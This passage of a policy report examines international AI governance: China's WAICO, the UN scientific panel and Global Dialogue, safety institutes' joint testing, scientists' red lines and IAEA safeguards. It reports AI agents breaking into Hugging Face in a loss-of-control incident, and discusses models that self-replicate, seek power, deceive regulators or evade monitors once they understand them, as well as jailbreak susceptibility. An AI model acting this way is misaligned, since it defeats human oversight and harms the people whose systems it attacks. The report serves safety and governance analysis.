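Magliveras gives slightly lower numbers, 13 votes for the 29 signatories and one vote for an organisation of three. But 13 is less than two-thirds of 20, and one vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained. The underlying worry is still sound, because an organisation that starts with three members could take decisions that look multilateral but rest on the agreement of two governments.

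China has no veto under these rules. If only 26 of the 38 members attended a meeting, 18 of them could pass a decision that China opposed. China's influence will come mainly from hosting the organisation and from supplying much of the technology and training that other members want.

WAICO's money comes first from members' annual contributions. The Council will base these on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and may consider each country's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can also earn money from projects and accept contributions from other governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve outside contributions, and they may not distort the organisation's aims. The Council will need to apply that safeguard strictly, because a company that sells AI models has an interest in the standards WAICO promotes.

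Any state can apply to join, subject to the Council's approval, and any member can leave after giving at least a year's notice.

### Members and absentees

SESEC lists the 37 countries that had signed by the end of July and counts Russia as part of Asia.

| Region | Members |
|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
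| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

A Chinese science-exchange centre estimates that these countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. They account for a much smaller share of its advanced AI. The list does not include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Israel, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or any member of the European Union. China is the only country on it whose companies train models close to the frontier.

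The absence of the United States matters more for safety than for development. An organisation that trains officials in Zambia or translates software for Laos can do useful work without American help. But if WAICO adopted a safety standard for frontier models, it would apply to Chinese developers but not to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Magliveras thinks that some states will never join because they already have binding rules, such as the EU's AI Act. This explanation seems incomplete, since a country could keep its own law and still take part in WAICO's training and research. Distrust of China is probably a bigger obstacle. Magliveras also cites a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa have all signed, but India, a founding member of BRICS, is not among the signatories, so the two groups' memberships differ.

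### Which of the five jobs it takes on

An international AI body could warn, assess, set standards, inspect or enforce. WAICO's agreement gives it a clear role in only one of these.

| Job | WAICO's role under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Warn | No duty to report incidents and no alert system |
| Assess | Members share good practice and cooperate on science, but WAICO does not test models |
| Set standards | Members align technical standards, governance rules and development strategies |
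| Inspect | None |
| Enforce | None |

Much of WAICO's other work is outside these five jobs. It is to help countries build AI skills, encourage open-source development, and run a platform that matches countries that need AI with suppliers. The RCC is a communications group of post-Soviet states, six of which have joined WAICO. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as technical standards, compatible systems and open source. It includes safe and ethical AI among the aims but lists no function for it.

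China has never proposed inspection or enforcement for AI, so their absence is unsurprising. The absence of warnings is more surprising, because China's 2025 action plan asked for shared information about risks and for emergency responses. The Council could still fill this gap by setting up a working group and a list of officials who can be reached at any hour. This would cost little, require no inspectors, and give Brazil and Kenya someone to call.

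Standards could also make AI safer. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, argues that WAICO could improve safety worldwide if it encouraged stricter testing of Chinese models. She points to studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak" than comparable Western ones, meaning that users could more easily talk them out of their safeguards. Many members have no institute of their own that can test a frontier model, so a common test would help them decide which models to allow in their hospitals and ministries.

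A hypothetical case shows where this help would stop. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model to find software flaws. Its engineers discover that the model can also break into hospital networks, but the company still plans to publish the weights in two weeks. A worried employee tells a regulator in Kenya.

Kenya could take the matter to the Secretariat and ask the other members to discuss it. If the Council met in time, it could ask China to delay the release. If consensus failed and all 38 members voted, the request would need 26 votes, so China and 12 others could block it. WAICO could also draw up a common test for hacking ability and train Kenyan officials to use it, which would help with the next model more than with this one.

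But none of WAICO's functions would let it demand the company's test results, send experts to the data centre or order the company to delay the release. If Beijing replied that the model was safe, Kenya would have to take its word. Chinese regulators might stop the release, but they could do that without WAICO. After the release, nobody could recall the copies, and hospitals in other member states might already have learned of the model through WAICO's matching platform. Kenya's strongest protest would be to leave the organisation, which would take a year and could mean losing the training it joined for.

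WAICO covers only civilian AI, so it could not deal with the case if the Chinese army had trained the model. It would also give Kenya no more standing in Washington than it has now if an American company had trained the model. WAICO is therefore a poor substitute for an agency like the IAEA, though it does not claim to be one. IAEA inspectors can check a government's declarations on site.

### Supporters, critics and China's reply

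António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and spoke in Shanghai the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. Guterres's presence makes it harder to describe WAICO as an attack on the UN, but his support does not make it a UN body.

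WAICO also has support from outside government. David Gowu, president of TICON Africa, an association of technology professionals, thinks WAICO arrives as African countries look for ways to build their own AI instead of only using other people's, according to ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body*. This is the best argument for the organisation, because most of its members have little say over how frontier companies build their models, and WAICO offers them training and a vote.

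The critics' main complaint is that China is building a rival to the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an effort to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". That is legally accurate, since WAICO is independent, but its agreement commits it to promoting "convergence" with the UN's work on AI.

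WAICO and the UN could converge if WAICO adopts what the UN decides, or if WAICO's members agree on a position in Shanghai and take it to the UN as a bloc. Magliveras cites an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which suggests that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions. He thinks the UN has left room for this because its own AI initiatives cannot produce binding rules, and he adds that WAICO might produce binding principles and guidelines. However, he describes WAICO's functions as aligning, promoting and sharing, which are a weak basis for imposing obligations on members.

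In CEIAS's collection of expert views, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression, worries more about how an institution gradually shapes what governments accept as good practice than about treaties. Caster argues that it does this by training officials, setting standards and bringing governments together. Members could then promote China's approach in more powerful organisations. Caster thinks that approach favours state control of information over human rights. Caster calls Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe but accepts that China's bid for leadership is so far more aspiration than achievement.

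Blablová expects influence to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. On the evidence so far, she sees WAICO mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. Her account is more convincing because those projects already exist, while WAICO has no standards. It also fits Kendra Schaefer's prediction about the spread of Chinese technology. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative and leaves open whether members will help write the standards or adopt China's.

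But the supply of free Chinese models may not last. The economist Alicia García Herrero, writing for CEIAS, points out that a company cannot charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone can download. Chinese AI companies also compete so fiercely that they make almost no visible profit from their models. If they ran short of money or stopped publishing their best work, WAICO would have less to offer.

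China replies that it is helping other countries become independent. Guo said on 26 October that every country had a right to the basic capabilities to develop AI independently, and that China respected each country's "digital sovereignty", according to the Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026*. This is partly true, because a ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it even if relations with the supplier break down, whereas an American company can switch off access to a closed model. But the ministry would still depend on China for newer versions, and perhaps for chips and engineers.

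Chinese commentators also direct the charge of bloc-building at Washington. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes an analysis by a Chinese research institute that contrasts WAICO, open to every state, with American export controls and exclusive small groups. In November the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, and a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether it would affect Xi's coming meeting with Trump. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied on 16 November that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

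WAICO is more open to new members than a group of ten, at least on paper, but its Council has not yet had a chance to show that it is independent of the host country. A decision to adopt a safety test that Chinese companies opposed would be good evidence of independence.

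## Shared scientific assessment by the UN, scientists and safety institutes

WAICO's members cannot test frontier models themselves, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to do so. These countries could rely on an American or Chinese assessment, but both governments have companies to protect. A warning from either government about the other country's models can look like an advertisement for its own country's models. Other governments have more reason to believe an assessment that scientists from both countries wrote together.

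### The UN panel and the vote on its members

The UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel writes one "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs when it thinks them necessary. It summarises existing research and does not test models itself or tell governments which laws to pass. The Assembly also confined it to civilian AI, so it cannot study errors like the false intelligence report that almost led American troops to board a Chinese ship.

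The panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Secretary-General António Guterres chose the members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. All members serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

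The United States insisted on a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list of panel members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, Newsday reported. The American representative called the panel and the related Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle new technologies. The panel has no regulatory power, so the objection makes more sense as a worry about where its findings might lead. China asked the panel to make capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment, a "core issue". Ukraine objected to the Russian member's links with state institutions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence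 Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

Governments had already argued about how much influence they should have over the scientists. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and richer countries fiercely opposed this. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, also alleges close ties between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Some such ties are hard to avoid because companies pay for much of the research and employ many of the people who understand it. Britain has asked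 the panel to publish its rules for handling evidence and disagreement, which would help readers judge how much the ties matter.

### What the panel has found

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after three months' work. Bengio said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report covers health, jobs, human rights and culture as well as safety. Its most important finding on safety is that companies largely design the tests of their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

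The panel's report contains findings that are awkward for both the United States and China, which is some evidence that the panel is independent. It notes that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and that American developers set their own danger thresholds without outside checks. It also finds that developers of open-weight models, which China promotes, have almost no ability to prevent misuse. But the report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so a Chinese or American member could still disown an awkward finding.

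Eryk Salvaggio objects in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) that the panel defines AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who build them. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, a government that needs to know who should report the incident has to look for the company that ran the agent, and a definition that leaves companies out does not help it.

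The panel's first brief, published on 21 September, assessed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents about two months earlier. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio lists three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three came together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. The assessment gave governments without their own AI institutes a careful account of an American accident that Washington had no duty to explain to them.

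### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

The panel must present its findings at each Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all 193 member states as well as companies, researchers and campaigners. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, it also reports to the General Assembly up to twice a year and hears governments' views. This lets governments question the scientists, but not edit their conclusions.

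The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the panel released its report. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, but they did not negotiate an agreement. In September, the co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary with four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. These were that AI has great promise but wide-ranging effects, that countries are unequal in computing power, data and skills, that governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, and that no government or company can govern AI alone.

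None of the four mentions loss of control, incident reports or tests of frontier models, although the panel had covered the control problem and the weakness of current tests. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of an international law journal, found that governments' statements offered very little on where states could act to keep AI from threatening peace or security. According to the post, access to the technology was the only theme that could produce real commitments.

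The governments' priorities explain much of this. More than 1,500 written submissions arrived before the meeting. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. Song Haitao, one of the panel's two Chinese members, told the meeting that developing countries lacked the ability to assess AI, audit its safety and set standards, Xinhua reported. Song also praised China's work to close the gap, so the remark was partly promotion. But it suggests a way to combine the two priorities, because a country that learns to test models builds its technical capacity and improves safety.

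A second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the panel's next annual report as its starting point. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also seek "common understandings on priority areas" among governments before a UN review that September. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) points out that their predecessors could not settle even the scope of AI governance. The panel's members serve until 2029, but the Dialogue has no mandate to meet again after New York.

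### Whether AI could wait for the climate panel's method

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much bigger role. They help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists attend the approval session and can refuse a change that contradicts the evidence. A cycle of reports takes six to seven years.

Line-by-line approval is slow, but governments find it harder to call a sentence foreign propaganda once they have accepted it. Approval does not bind anyone to act. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, and two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report at a climate conference. Governments can also remove useful facts during approval. In 2014 they cut charts of emissions by country income group from a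 summary, though the charts remained in the full report.

This pace would be too slow for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued for six years, the tasks would become at least a thousand times longer. This is not a forecast, but a summary that took six years to approve would describe systems people no longer used. At the same rate, even a year-old report would describe systems that could complete tasks only a third to an eighth as long as current systems can. The shorter briefs are therefore more useful for safety than the annual report, although Oweke notes that they get less scientific scrutiny.

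According to Digital Watch, Bengio has acknowledged that AI researchers also agree with each other less than climate scientists do. Diplomats negotiating each line of a report could exploit these disagreements. A sensible compromise would let the scientists publish without approval and then ask each government to state, within perhaps two months, which findings it accepts. This would keep much of the political value of approval without delaying publication.

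The *International AI Safety Report* already works without government approval, although the IPCC inspired it, as Bengio recalls in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to include. They published an interim report in 2024, full reports in 2025 and 2026, and shorter updates in between. The report covers only general-purpose AI and its risks, so it can examine safety in more depth than the UN panel can.

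The two bodies are not independent. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the safety report on several points, including the claim that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. A sceptical government should therefore not count a conclusion they share as two separate findings.

### Safety institutes and their joint tests

AI safety institutes are government bodies that employ engineers to test models, often before release. Their job is to find out what new models can do now, which governments cannot learn from reviews of published research. Britain set up the first institute in 2023. In November 2024, institutes or similar offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU formed an international network. The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation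 and science".

In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Later exercises tested models in ten languages and then examined AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive data or could carry out cyberattacks. The engineers wanted to compare their testing methods as much as to grade the models.

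The comparison matters because small differences in method can produce contradictory results. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts. An institute that lets it try once will probably report that it failed. An institute that allows 20 independent attempts will see at least one success 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). If one institute were American and the other Chinese, each might accuse the other of bias, even though both had tested the model honestly.

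China was not among the network's founders. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association gives those institutes a Chinese contact, but as a coalition of universities and laboratories it has less authority than a government office to promise that a Chinese developer will submit a model for testing. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative in Geneva to pool tests from organisations worldwide.

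American testing has become more closely tied to national competition. In September 2025 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated models from China's DeepSeek as less capable and less secure than American ones, and the US commerce secretary promoted the result as proof of American leadership. The findings may well have been right, but Beijing had little reason to accept them. CAISI has agreements to test models from five leading American developers before release. However, Tanner and colleagues report that an executive order of June 2026 created a separate early-access scheme, led by the Treasury and security agencies, which uses a classified process to decide which models it covers. If the most important results are also classified, even allied institutes may not see them. Washington and Beijing could still go ahead with their planned exchange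 of testing practices, since it concerns methods and not results.

### Red lines agreed by Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists can also make joint recommendations, which the UN panel is not allowed to do. Leading Chinese and Western researchers write public statements together at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that began in England in October 2023. Participants have included Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines for AI systems.

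| Red line | What no AI system should do | What a government would have to define |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication or self-improvement | "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | How much human involvement counts as approval |
| Seeking power | Unduly increase its own power and influence | Which increases are undue |
| Weapons | Substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction | How much help is substantial |
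| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks alone that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | How large the loss must be |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its makers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines | How often is consistently |

The scientists asked governments to register models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds", so that officials would know about those in their own countries. In Venice six months later, they called AI safety "a global public good" and asked states to agree on how to prepare for emergencies and to fund verification research. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to require developers to show before deployment that their systems were safe, and to agree on red lines that others could verify.

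These statements show that Chinese and Western experts can describe the same dangers in the same words, but not that a red line would hold. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on their own, but they crossed the red line on cyberattacks only if the harm was "serious", and nobody has the authority to decide that. Laboratories in both countries are also working on AI that helps to improve itself, which the first red line permits as long as people approve and assist. Such a line needs a numerical limit or a test, because without one a developer can keep moving closer to it while claiming to respect it.

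### What rivals can share without giving away capability

Critics of joint safety research worry that it will teach a rival how to build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether joint projects would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols (agreed procedures for tasks such as testing) may be suitable for cooperation. The same three questions can be asked about other kinds of work, and the answers often differ within a single field.

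| Kind of work | Reasonable to share | Better kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | How to set up a test, count attempts and report uncertainty | Questions about weapons, and tricks for drawing out dangerous skills |
| Incident data | When an incident happened, what harm it did and which safeguard failed | Software flaws that nobody has repaired yet |
| Monitoring tools | Basic software for recording and stopping agents' actions | The exact settings that protect a company's own systems |
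| Safer training | Theory and experiments on small models | Methods in use on frontier models |

Even harmless test questions lose their value when they circulate, because models can memorise the answers during training. The panel notes that evaluators increasingly keep their questions private for this reason. Instead of sharing questions, American and Chinese institutes could agree on a method, write their own questions and run them on an open-weight model that both can download. If their results differed, they would learn something about their tests without either seeing the other's questions.

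A less obvious risk is that a detailed public description of a monitoring tool could help future models, as well as human attackers, avoid it. In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

Research on safer training is the hardest to share because the same technique can make a model both safer and more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, came partly from safety research and then helped turn erratic language models into ChatGPT. A joint project on frontier training methods could therefore help the country that is behind catch up, even if every scientist involved cared only about safety.

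Industry leaders already support the safer kinds of sharing. At the Security Council meeting where Fu Cong spoke in September 2026, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for sharing information about threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use. Companies would gain from common rules that also applied to their competitors, but this does not make the proposals less useful.

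### Whether shared science leads to shared policy

The history of environmental treaties only partly supports the idea that governments act together once scientists agree. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, a year before scientists had firmly established what was causing the hole over Antarctica. Manufacturers expected to sell substitutes, so the limits looked affordable. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Agreement about the danger helped in both cases, but the cost of acting seems to have mattered more.

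Shared assessment of AI has so far changed the vocabulary more than the policy. Participants in a closed discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that the safety report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law, and that California's rules on reporting incidents draw on the report. This is an achievement, because officials who sort incidents in the same way will find it easier to exchange warnings, but adopting the categories does not in itself require anyone to slow down.

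Bessent proposed the incident channel the day before the UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The United States had voted against the panel seven months earlier. Washington therefore did not need the brief to conclude that it should talk to Beijing, and a well-publicised accident may have been more persuasive than any report.

Shared science could still help with the harder step of mutual restraint. A joint assessment could make a government more aware of the danger and more confident that its rival sees it too, because each would know that the other had received the same evidence from its own scientists. The assessment would have much more effect if the scientists could see unpublished test results from both countries. At present they depend largely on what developers choose to disclose, and a government cannot learn from a review of published research whether its rival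 is hiding a dangerous project.

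## How the International Atomic Energy Agency detects cheating

States have hidden nuclear projects from one another for decades, and part of the IAEA's job is to find them. Most proposals for an AI inspectorate borrow from the agency. Its inspectors are good at tracking nuclear material that a government has declared but weaker at finding undeclared material, and they have no power to punish violations.

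### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first plan for international control of nuclear energy went much further than anything that exists today. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN an authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with uranium mines. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no Security Council member could veto the punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The two governments disagreed mainly about who should take the first risk, and neither was willing to take it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

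In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would help countries use nuclear energy for electricity, medicine and farming, and would make sure that they did not turn this help into weapons. The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, took effect on 29 July 1957. Under the Statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Agency inspects projects that it assists and those that states ask it to inspect. A country that built a reactor without the Agency's help therefore did not have to accept inspections.

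The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, closed much of this gap. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the states with nuclear weapons promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The Agency still provides technical help as well as inspections. In 2026 it expects to have about €129 million for technical cooperation, which includes cancer treatment and food safety, and €171 million in its regular budget for verification.

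### Different rules for different states

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. It does not require the five that qualify, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, to accept inspection, but all five have volunteered some facilities for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspection only of specified sites and materials. The IAEA's yearly findings reflect these differences, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports.

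| States | What the IAEA can check | The most it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Non-nuclear-weapon states with an Additional Protocol | All nuclear material, with wider access to sites and information | All nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use |
| Non-nuclear-weapon states without one | All nuclear material, with less access beyond declared sites | The declared material remains in peaceful use |
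| India, Israel and Pakistan | Specified facilities and items | Those items remain in peaceful use |
| The five nuclear-weapon states | Facilities that they volunteer and the IAEA selects | Material there remains in peaceful use, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |

The Additional Protocol is an extra agreement that the IAEA developed after inspectors missed a secret programme in Iraq.

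A non-nuclear-weapon state may also take nuclear material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine, since the NPT bans nuclear weapons but not every military use of nuclear energy. The state must first agree on arrangements with the Agency.

The unequal rules limit how much the IAEA's experience applies to AI. The Agency has never had to check whether the United States or China was limiting its nuclear weapons programme, but an inspectorate for frontier AI would have to start with those two countries.

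### What a state declares and what inspectors count

Safeguards begin with a declaration, in which a government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it is and in what form, and supplies the design of each facility. Under the current rule, the government must report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. An older rule required the design only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, which left inspectors little time to study the plant and plan their checks. Iran stopped applying the current rule in 2021. It is the only state with significant nuclear activities and full safeguards that does not apply it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

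Inspectors then need to know how much missing material would matter. They use a unit called the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists these amounts, along with estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. The agency's standard timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should be able to detect a diversion, roughly follow those estimates.

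| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
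| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The time estimates assume the state has already built its workshops and tested the rest of the bomb. The quantities allow for losses during manufacture. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and some critics think a skilled designer could now build one with much less, which would make the 8 kg threshold too high.

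To find out whether anything is missing, inspectors use the same arithmetic as a shopkeeper checking stock:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and has 540 kg at the end. The gap is 500 + 200 − 150 − 540 = 10 kg, which is more than one significant quantity. If the plant stores plutonium in sealed fuel rods, the gap should be zero, and inspectors will investigate any other result. If it dissolves plutonium in acid and pumps it through tanks, a gap is normal, because some material sticks to the pipes and no measurement is exact.

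### Why accounting alone cannot catch a careful thief

The bigger the plant, the more material can disappear within the measurement error. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant and 1% for a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. A reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, therefore has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

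The 80 kg is a standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the true value. If inspectors set their alarm to sound only 5% of the time when nothing had been stolen, it would sound at a shortfall of about 132 kg. If someone stole 8 kg over the year, the alarm would sound only about 6% of the time. A thief would have to take about 263 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, before the chance of an alarm reached 95%.

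Balancing the plutonium accounts every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. A month's plutonium is about 667 kg, and a 1% measurement error is less than 7 kg, so the sudden theft of 8 kg would trigger an alarm about a third of the time. But a thief could take 0.7 kg a month instead. Adding up the monthly results would not solve this if the plant's instruments had a constant bias, because the error would accumulate each month.

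### Seals, cameras and visits

Seals and cameras cover some of what accounting misses. A seal shows inspectors whether someone has opened a container, though it does not prevent anyone from doing so. Cameras record movements in storage halls and around reactors. If the seals are intact and the recordings have no gaps, inspectors can rely on their last measurement instead of repeating it. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Once it is lost, inspectors have to measure the material again, and they may never establish what happened in the meantime.

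During visits, inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports, count and weigh items, measure their radiation and send samples to laboratories. They can test a random sample of items instead of every one. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each, and a thief has emptied ten of them to collect one significant quantity. Inspectors who test 20 containers at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container. But if each container holds 8 kg, the thief needs to empty only one, and inspectors who test 20 have only a 20% chance of finding it. Stores with a few large items therefore need more tests or better seals.

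The glossary lists ways in which a state might hide a diversion, and inspectors have an answer to each.

| Method of concealment | How inspectors can respond |
|---|---|
| Tamper with a seal or camera | Examine the equipment and look for gaps in the recordings |
| Falsify a shipment | Compare the sender's records with the receiver's |
| Replace fuel with dummies | Measure the radiation of items chosen at random |
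| Borrow material from another plant for the inspection | Visit both plants at once, or at short notice |
| Hide a theft in the measurement error | Add up the gaps over several periods and check the plant's instruments |
| Keep inspectors out | Report the refusal to the Board of Governors |

The last and crudest method is to refuse inspectors entry. The Statute entitles them to access "at all times to all places and data" needed to account for safeguarded material, but they have no technical answer to a refusal and cannot force their way in.

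### From an evaluation to the Security Council

The IAEA evaluates each country as a whole about once a year. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information that analysts compare: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, including news, scientific papers and reports from other governments. The Agency's software collects open-source material twice a day, and an analyst responsible for the country confirms or discards each item. If one country reports selling uranium to a neighbour that has not reported buying any, the analyst has a reason to investigate. Comparing sources in this way is the system's main strength, because a state that cheats has to keep several sets of evidence consistent.

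Analysts also work out how each state could get a bomb. For example, a state could divert used fuel, secretly extract its plutonium at a declared plant and turn it into metal at a hidden workshop. Inspectors can then concentrate on the steps easiest to detect. For states with an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The EU (2026) counted 75 states with this conclusion and 63 whose evaluation was still open. An open evaluation means that the Agency cannot yet rule out undeclared activities, not that it accuses the state of having them.

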